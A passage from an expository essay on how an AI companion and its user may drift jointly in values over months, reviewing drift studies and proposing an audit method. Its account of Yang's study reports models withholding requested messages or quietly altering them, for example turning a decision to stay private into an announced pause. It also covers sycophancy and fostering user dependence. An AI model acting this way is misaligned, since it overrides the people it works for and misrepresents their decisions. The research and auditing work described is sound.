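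The measure works only for extreme cases. Human raters agreed well about replies near the ends of the scale (α = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all about those in the middle. Showing LLM judges the whole conversation did not help them agree about the middle replies. Chen suggests that the meaning of such replies depends on the user's circumstances. "I'm here with you" may be harmless to someone with close friends but encourage dependence in someone without any. The test can therefore distinguish two deliberately opposed relationships, but a change as slow as Otto's would remain for months in the range where raters disagree. Chen also used small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and no logs from companion apps.

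### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next piece of text with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

Here *q* is the tested model's probability for each possible continuation *y*, and *p* is the reference model's. *D* is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

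In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using three bullet points and an academic tone. Each turn included a request that conflicted with the rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, so the experiment measured drift in the simulated user. Divergence fluctuated in both experiments without growing steadily. When the researchers reminded the simulated customers of their goals, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%.

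To estimate where the drift would settle, Dongre and colleagues related each change in *D* to its current level:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

A negative *b* means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The change is zero at −*a*/*b*, called the equilibrium. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, *a* is 29.2 and *b* is −1.43, so the equilibrium is about 20.4.

This is weaker evidence than it seems for a force that restores the model's behaviour. If *D* were random noise around a fixed average, *b* would be about −1 and the equation would explain about half the variation. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, *b* is −1.05 and the equation explains 49%. The result is evidence against steady accumulation, but eight turns provide only seven changes to analyse. With reminders, the smaller model's *b* is −2.44, which would make each swing larger than the last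 if the equation held.

The choice of reference model matters more for companions. GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation as the tested model, so if the conversation had shifted both in the same way, *D* would not have shown the shift. To detect drift in Otto, the reference should be the same model without the nine months of history.

It is also hard to tell why reminders work. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, tested a short message containing an identity reminder and a format example. The message improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points on one set of strict formatting tasks, but a similar message with no mention of the persona worked just as well. Interrupting a long conversation may help even without a reminder of the model's identity.

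### Beliefs that move with the conversation

Geng and colleagues measured something closer to values. They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate a model from another family for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

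The researchers also gave models tasks in which each available action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted on 40.0% of these tasks, a much higher rate than for its stated beliefs, while GPT-5's behaviour shifted less than its stated beliefs. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then stabilised, but behaviour kept changing. If a companion followed the same pattern, the messages Otto drafts for Tess could keep changing after his stated opinions had settled.

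These shifts were large partly because the other model was trying to persuade the first, and the researchers chose safety questions on which the two had disagreed. Most users don't hold formal debates with their companions. A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the right baseline is the rate of change without any conversation. Since the other model argued the opposite side, a shift towards its position could be ordinary convergence rather than joint drift.

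### What might reconcile the results

Suppose Otto starts at 20 on the acceptability scale. In the spring version, he moves halfway back to 20 in each session, as a spring returns to its resting point after a pull. In the running-total version, he keeps every push and never moves back. The table uses invented numbers to compare a single push of 20 points with a push of 3 points in every session.

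| After session | Spring, one push | Running total, one push | Spring, steady push | Running total, steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 40.0 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.0 | 50.0 |

Dongre and colleagues compare the behaviour they observed to a spring, and Chen compares relational stance to a running total. Neither comparison fits the results perfectly. Chen's models stopped moving after about six turns, whereas a running total under steady pressure would keep moving until it reached the end of the scale. Dongre and colleagues' spring settles away from the reference, so behaviour can be stable and still differ consistently from what someone asked for.

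A model may move quickly to a level set by the general character of the conversation and stay near it until that character changes, which would explain most of the findings. Two opposed histories would then keep the same model at different levels, while a single stray remark would have little lasting effect. Stated beliefs in Geng and colleagues' experiment also changed early, but behaviour kept changing, which fits this explanation less well.

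The three groups also measured different things: compliance with a task, opinions on moral and political questions, and the model's place in a user's life. A companion could stop changing on one of these measures while still changing on another.

Another explanation is that the other party to the conversation often had a fixed script or goal. In the earlier worked example, if Tess stays at 30, Otto settles at 36, and a researcher would correctly report that his drift had levelled off. But he always settles 6 points above her current position, so once she starts to follow him, both keep climbing. Tests with an unchanging user can therefore find a companion stable even if that companion would drift jointly with a real person.

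### Holding on to an old picture of the user

A companion can also fail by changing too little when the user changes. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in". The schema is the model's picture of the user, built from earlier exchanges, and lock-in occurs when the model follows that picture over a present instruction without the user's permission. This is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user wants to hear now. It also differs from Chen's lock-in, which concerns how the model positions itself in the relationship.

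In the October 2026 version of the study, Yang had six models each spend ten rounds discussing a staffing decision with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed the decision and asked for a message carrying out the new one. In a second scenario, a founder worked through plans to list a company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. The table shows what the models produced.

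| Model | Staffing message delivered, out of 45 | Delivered messages with unrequested changes | Board email faithful / altered / withheld, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

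The models' behavior depended on the earlier conversation. When five of the models received the staffing request with no history, they delivered all 130 messages. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider, whether the new decision was to bring Alex back or to rule that out. When asked directly for advice, the models gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases, so they differed mainly in whether they acted on that opinion without being asked.

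Withholding a message isn't always a fault, since a good adviser might also question a sudden reversal. Altering the message is harder to defend. In the board scenario, the founder had decided to stay private, but the altered emails announced a pause or delay.

Yang then tested how people respond to such changes in an experiment with 360 participants and a scripted assistant. All participants first backed a start-up and later asked for a letter cancelling their investment. Sixty of them received a letter suspending it instead, and 45 (75%) sent that letter. Eleven of those 45 still gave cancellation as their final intention. The other 34 did not, so the letter may have changed what some of them wanted as well as what they did.

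Sycophancy could help move Tess and Otto to the September norm, and schema lock-in could then make it harder to leave. Suppose that in October Tess asks Otto to draft an apology to her father. Otto might draw on months of complaints and write that she still needs distance, and she might send it. This would resemble the chatbot's influence on itself that Mehta and colleagues estimated from real logs. But Yang tested business decisions after ten rounds, so nobody yet knows whether months of personal conversation would make the effect stronger.

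### Where personas go

Personas that depend only on written instructions tend to fade. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds in an older Llama model in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, and suggested that the model's attention to its opening instructions weakens as a conversation grows. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025), models followed their assigned personas less faithfully over long dialogues. In conversations about the persona, the general quality of their replies converged on that of models without one. Chen's results suggest that a persona maintained by shared history may last longer.

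*The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced the default character to a direction in a model's activations, the internal numbers that steering vectors alter. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely it is behaving like its usual assistant character, and the paper calls that position "somewhat fragile". According to The Decoder, technical explanations and well-defined tasks keep models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests for self-reflection push them away from it. Companion users are likely to send many such disclosures and requests.

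The trade site PPC Land reports that the user's latest message strongly predicted a model's position on the axis but only weakly predicted how far it had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that models respond mostly to the latest message, which seems to conflict with Chen's lock-in. But Chen's probe was neutral, so it did little to move the model and made the effect of the history easier to see. If the latest message usually dominates, Otto might change on an emotional evening and recover the next morning. A trend over months could then come largely from Tess having more such evenings.

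Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between two models on 20 controversial topics. Whatever the topic, copies of the same model tended to end up in a style typical of that model, which the researchers call an attractor. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's usual styles, but unequally. For example, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' styles, while GPT-4.1 nano's style shifted easily.

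Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's finding that in more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. The small push in the worked example works the same way. But the two copies share the same tendencies and talk only to each other, whereas Tess sleeps, gets bored and has other people to talk to.

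### What remains untested with real users

The longest records of real companions come from single cases. In *Training Stratigraphy*, Claude and Luo (2026) describe more than 47,000 messages over eight months between one person and an AI, which is listed as an author. They report patterns of behaviour that survived changes to the AI's instructions. But the conversations ran on more than one version of the model, and those best placed to notice a change were also part of the relationship. *Layered Observation of Persona Drift in Long-Running LLM Companions* (2026) covers one companion over about 78 days, as observed by its operator. *RealCompanion* is a step towards broader evidence, with 65 probes about the companion's side of real interactions.

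No one has yet run the copied-conversation probe on several months of logs from ordinary companion users while repeatedly measuring the same users' values. Such a study could show whether a companion's stance survives when the app replaces old messages with summaries, and whether it keeps shifting as the user's values shift. It could also test what happens when someone like Tess changes her mind. If she began to defend her father, Otto's answers might stay near 79, which would mean the shared history was holding them there, or they might fall with hers, which would mean they had been following hers all along.

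## How to audit a conversation that runs for months

An audit of Tess and Otto has to establish how far each one's values moved and whether, in January, the two would have accepted the norm they held in September. Most of the tools already exist, including questionnaires, LLM judges and a way to question a copy of the companion without disturbing the original. The hard part is combining these tools over many months, using material as private as a family quarrel.

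### Why checking one step at a time fails

Suppose a reviewer compares each session with the one before and objects only if Tess's rating has risen by more than 5 points. In the worked example, her rating never rises by more than 1.2 points between sessions, so the reviewer would approve all 40 sessions even though it rose from 30 to 75. A reviewer who applied the same limit to the total change since January would object at the seventh session.

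Reviewers may also become more tolerant as they go. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people act as auditors. In each of 16 rounds, the auditor saw a photograph of a jar of pennies with an estimate of its contents, and could approve the estimate by signing a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. Auditors earned 4% of each estimate they approved, with a small risk of a $5 penalty for approving a bad one. The jar always held about $10. Half the auditors saw estimates near $10 for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Over the last six rounds, the auditors who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of the estimates, compared with 24% for the others.

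In a second experiment, 74 people stopped approving after 12 rounds and made their own estimates. These averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump, which suggests that the gradual rise shifted people's judgment a little.

These results are now weak evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors comment on their joint papers, that a direct replication had not confirmed the results and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The second experiment's test of approval rates also wrongly uses 200 observations, when 74 people making two decisions each gives 148. Someone seems to have treated the percentages as counts out of 100.

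The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a separate experiment in which people cheated twice as often when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. The experiment tested people's own conduct rather than how they judge others, so the case against step-by-step review rests mainly on arithmetic, which applies even if a reviewer's standards never change.

### The procedure

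1. Before the first conversation, Tess rates about 60 short cases from 0 to 100 for acceptability. Some involve cutting off relatives, for offences ranging from one remark to theft, but most have nothing to do with families. She also fills in a standard value scale and writes down some limits in her own words, such as never keeping her son from his grandparents.
2. The researcher puts the same cases to Otto many times with an empty memory, and saves the answers with the model's version and instructions.
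3. Every month, both parties answer a fixed subset of the cases. Otto answers through a copy, which the researcher then discards. Tess answers outside the app and at least a day after a chat, because Sherif found that some influence appeared only once the partner had left.
4. A comparison group answers the same questions over the same months. Ideally, chance decides who starts using a companion now and who waits. Few people will wait for nine months, so the comparison may have to be with users of a less flattering companion.
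5. At the end, the researcher draws the same number of excerpts at random from every session in which the norm came up, including sessions that look harmless.
6. Judges rate all the excerpts in one batch, in shuffled order and without dates. They score Tess's position and Otto's separately, and record how serious the relative's offence was.
7. The researcher fits a line to each party's scores, compares the result with the monthly probes and the comparison group, and applies the starting-point test.

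Rating everything in one batch matters because a provider may update the judge model between January and September. The researcher should also choose the norms before reading the log, because out of 50 unchanged norms, about one would appear to have risen by more than two standard errors by chance.

Having a model infer Tess's values from her messages would take less work than giving her questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers have validated them, and that a person's silence on a subject is not evidence about their state of mind. They also point to a Western bias in existing measures. A judge trained mostly on Western ideas of independence might rate ordinary deference to parents as a problem.

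### What forty sessions can show

Suppose the judge's score for each session has a standard error of 10 points. The difference between two adjacent sessions' scores then has a standard error of √2 × 10, or about 14 points. That is nearly 12 times the drift of 1.2 points, so no reviewer could detect the drift by comparing those two sessions.

A straight line through all the sessions does much better. If σ is the error in one session and *n* is the number of evenly spaced sessions, the standard error of the slope is

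SE = σ × √[12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))]

| Sessions | Standard error of the slope | Drift of 1.2 divided by the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 8.8 |

After eight sessions, or a month at two sessions a week, the drift is indistinguishable from noise, but after 40 it is nearly nine standard errors from zero. The standard error falls quickly because a longer series has more readings and spreads them over more time.

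Joint drift also requires both parties to end outside their starting range. The fitted rise from the first session to the last has a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to show that a pair scoring near 75 and 79 has left a starting range of 20 to 30. It is much harder to tell who is leading, because Otto's lead over Tess settles at 3.6 points and the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 2.2.

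### When the judge's errors are related

The calculation assumes that errors in different sessions are independent. In practice, Tess might complain sarcastically about her aunt for three weeks, and the judge might misread the sarcasm every time. Suppose the errors in adjacent sessions have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further session. The slope's standard error then rises from 0.14 to 0.23, and the drift is 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 8.8. With a correlation of 0.8 that fades in the same way, the drift is 3.5 standard errors from zero. It is still detectable in both cases, but a weaker drift might not be.

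Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges have errors of the same size and any two have a correlation of *r*, the error of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*]

Five independent judges would reduce an error of 10 points to 4.5. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.6, they would reduce it only to 8.2, and no number of judges could bring it below 7.7. Judges that run on similar models probably share many errors, so adding a few human raters may help more than adding another dozen models.

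If a judge grows more lenient by half a point each session, the measured drift includes that extra half point per session, and adding more sessions only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Shuffling the excerpts and removing dates reduces this error, but the text can still reveal when an excerpt was written, for example through pet names that the pair began using in June.

Researchers can test a judge for such bias before using it. Chen wrote pairs of equally warm replies in which only one directed the user towards other people. In other pairs, a cold reply encouraged dependence and a warm one did not. Two LLM judges scored the replies in both kinds of pair the full six points of the scale apart, so warmth had not biased their scores. These examples were clear-cut, though, unlike most of Otto's replies.

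Giving the judge the whole log could introduce another error. *RealCompanion* cites a test called HorizonBench, in which all 25 models tended to pick the value a simulated person had held before a change. A judge that had read everything since January might likewise attribute Tess's old view to her in September, which would hide the drift.

### Asking the January pair about the September norm

For Otto's side of the starting-point test, the researcher repeatedly asks a fresh copy of the original model whether it would support the norm that one critical remark from a parent justifies ending contact permanently.

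Otto knew nothing about Tess's family in January, so a question without background may not fairly test a norm that grew out of real events. A summary taken from Otto's stored notes would bring the drift into the test, because the notes may already call the aunt toxic. A fairer version would list what each relative said and did, without describing anyone's character. Someone who doesn't know what the audit is looking for should write the list.

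Companions can also disappear at short notice. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how China's two largest AI platforms closed their customised personas in July 2026, ten days after announcing the closure. The answers saved in January protect against this if they cover a wide enough range of cases.

The researcher can't interview Tess as she was in January, so the best substitute is what she recorded at the time. If she rated cutting off a parent 15 when the reason was one remark and 80 when it was years of theft, the September norm fails when judged by her own answers. Such records have limits, since she may have spent only seconds rating a case she had never thought about.

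The researcher can also ask her in September how she would have rated the norm in January. Her present view will bias the answer, but the researcher can use the January records to correct it. Suppose she tries to recall her January ratings of 30 cases, and on average remembers them as 25 points more permissive than they were. If she then guesses that she would have rated the September norm 45, subtracting 25 gives a better estimate of 20.

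A third substitute is a group of people who resemble January Tess and have never used a companion. It would be better to choose people whose answers to the 60 cases were close to hers than to match them on age and sex. *RealCompanion* cites a measurement in which demographics explained only 1.5% of the variance in how two people respond, so matching on age and sex would achieve little. The group can consider the September norm with the same list of events that the fresh copy of Otto received.

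When the substitutes disagree, the record Tess made in January should count most, because only that came from her before Otto could influence it. If she recorded nothing close to the norm, the test may be inconclusive.

### Changes that can imitate or hide drift

People may reinterpret a scale as they change, which researchers call response shift. In January, Tess might give a 50 to something she would forgive in a friend. By September, she might give a 50 to something she would do herself, so her score could stay the same even though her standards had changed. Questions about concrete choices are less prone to this problem, so the probes should include some, such as whether she would attend her father's birthday a week after he criticised her.

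Most researchers treat response shift as an error to remove. A patient who rates the same pain lower after a terrible month has recalibrated the scale, and the pain is no better. With values, it is harder to separate a change in the scale from a change in what is being measured. If Tess now calls it cruel for her sister to criticise her and no longer calls it cruel to cut her sister off, she has redefined "cruel", but this may also be the change the audit is meant to detect. The researcher should ask her to explain a few ratings each time and keep the explanations with the numbers.

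Dropout can hide drift. Suppose 20 of 100 users drift by 45 points and the rest do not drift, so the average drift is 9 points. If half of the drifters leave the study, the average among the remaining users is 5. Researchers should therefore ask people in advance for permission to send them the final questions even if they stop using the companion.

Tess should also keep a short dated record of major events, including quarrels, so the researcher can check whether her relatives began to treat her worse. The fixed cases are less affected by such changes in her life because their details stay the same.

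Updates to the companion can produce a false trend. If Otto's score jumped by 32 points after session 20 and was otherwise flat, a straight line through the 40 sessions would still have a slope of about 1.2 points per session. A researcher who knows the update's date can add a separate term for the jump to the model. This doubles the slope's standard error to 0.27, but real drift of 1.2 points per session would still be 4.4 standard errors from zero. It is also worth recording when old messages are compressed into summaries. *ContextEcho*, which studied coding sessions, found that compression neither reliably reset persona drift nor amplified it.

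The questions themselves may change the relationship. If a researcher asks Tess every month about cutting off her father, she may start to think about doing so, or discuss the survey with Otto. Placing the family cases among many others should make the topic less obvious. Some participants, chosen at random, could answer only at the start and end. If they changed as much as those who answered monthly, the monthly questions probably had little effect.

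### Consent and other people in the log

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask for consent again during a study instead of relying on one form at the beginning. This suits a long audit, since Tess can't know in January what she will tell Otto in June. It also gives her more chances to withdraw, and the participants who have changed most may be the most likely to leave. Researchers have to accept that loss, but they could ask her in January whether they may keep earlier data if she leaves.

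Her consent does not cover her relatives. In the log, she describes her sister's texts and her son's behaviour, and neither of them agreed to take part. Deleting names would not protect them, because anyone who knows the family would recognise the events. The researcher should collect only excerpts relevant to the chosen norms and could run the judge inside the provider's systems, so that only the scores leave those systems.

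Mitchell and colleagues also mention local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds random noise to data before sending it. If the noise had a standard deviation of 50 points, an observer could learn very little about Tess from her rise of 45. Across 10,000 users, the same noise would add only half a point of error to the average. The method could reveal whether users of an app are drifting as a group, but it can't be used to audit one pair.

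### What outsiders can obtain

Users are the most practical source of conversation logs. Moore and colleagues obtained their logs from users, and *RealCompanion* released every message that ten people sent to a companion over months. An auditor also needs the hidden instructions, the stored memory and the dates of updates, which a downloaded chat history may leave out.

American reporting laws offer little help so far. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that the state laws mainly cover telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion operators to report annually, but only from 1 July 2027. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals and describe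 the operator's protocols on suicide, and may include nothing else. A text from the Hawaii Senate sets out nearly the same report, starting in 2028.

California's newer law for services open to children goes further. It requires risk assessments and independent audits, with most duties starting on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The California Senate says the audit findings will go to the state's attorney general. The assessments must cover severe psychological harm, among other dangers, but a slow change in what a teenager finds acceptable might not qualify. New York's new restrictions take effect on 1 January 2027. They prohibit a dozen kinds of companion feature for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

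China's reporting duty was the only one described here that was in force in early December 2026. Since 15 July, providers of services that simulate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction have had to file safety assessments with provincial regulators, for example when they launch a service or reach a million registered users. The assessments include how long people use the service and how the provider handles crises. According to Just Security, they have no separate category for emotional dependence, even though the rules forbid inducing it. The filings go to regulators, so they don't give independent researchers the transcripts or repeated measurements needed to audit drift.

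In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of their AI companions. Just Security reports that almost a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### When an audit should lead to action

Some messages need a response at once. If Tess wrote that she planned to hurt herself or someone else, nobody should wait for 40 sessions of data.

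A sensible threshold for slow drift would require clear movement by both parties after allowing for related errors and updates, a final norm outside the starting range, and a failed starting-point test. Even then, the first step should be to show Tess the evidence. She could read her January answers next to her September ones, with a few excerpts from the months between, and decide whether she has grown or given up something she cared about. Many people who donated their histories to Cheng and colleagues wanted to change their habits after seeing the figures.

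Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest habits that might help users earlier. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same question could treat that as a signal to stop or to ask for the strongest counterargument. For high-stakes decisions, they propose an independent check and a minimum delay. Tess could make it a rule in January to talk to a friend and wait two weeks before cutting anyone off. The paper reports no trial of these habits.

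The provider has more freedom to correct Otto than to correct Tess. If a copy of Otto with nine months of history endorses cutting off a father over one remark and a fresh copy doesn't, the provider can fix the fault without deciding what Tess ought to believe. It should avoid changing Otto's personality suddenly, given how users reacted to past companion updates. Secretly steering Tess back towards her January views would be another form of the influence the audit was meant to detect.

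There is a strong case against monitoring intimate conversations at all. People tell companions things they have told nobody else, partly because they expect no judgment. Someone questioning a religion or planning to leave a violent partner could be in danger if their family saw a record of their changing views. They might also stop confiding in anyone if they knew software was scoring them.

The records would also be useful to people with other aims. A company that can measure which replies shift users' values can also learn how to shift them. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the Chinese rules that forbid inducing dependence also forbid content that promotes separatism. A government with those concerns could find political uses for measurements of changes in citizens' values.

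False alarms are another problem, because each one might lead a stranger to read someone's private messages. Suppose a company checked 100,000 pairs that were not drifting, and flagged any upward slope of more than four standard errors. If the judge's errors were independent, the company would flag about three pairs. If the errors in adjacent sessions had a correlation of 0.8 and the company overlooked it, it would flag more than 5,000.

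Supporters of monitoring can reply that many providers already store these conversations, so refusing to audit them doesn't make them private and leaves the provider as the only party able to see a pattern. This is a good argument for opt-in audits whose results go to the user first, but a weaker one for scoring everyone. Providers can test companions on simulated histories and on logs from volunteers, which would catch many faults on Otto's side without tracking the values of people who never agreed to it.
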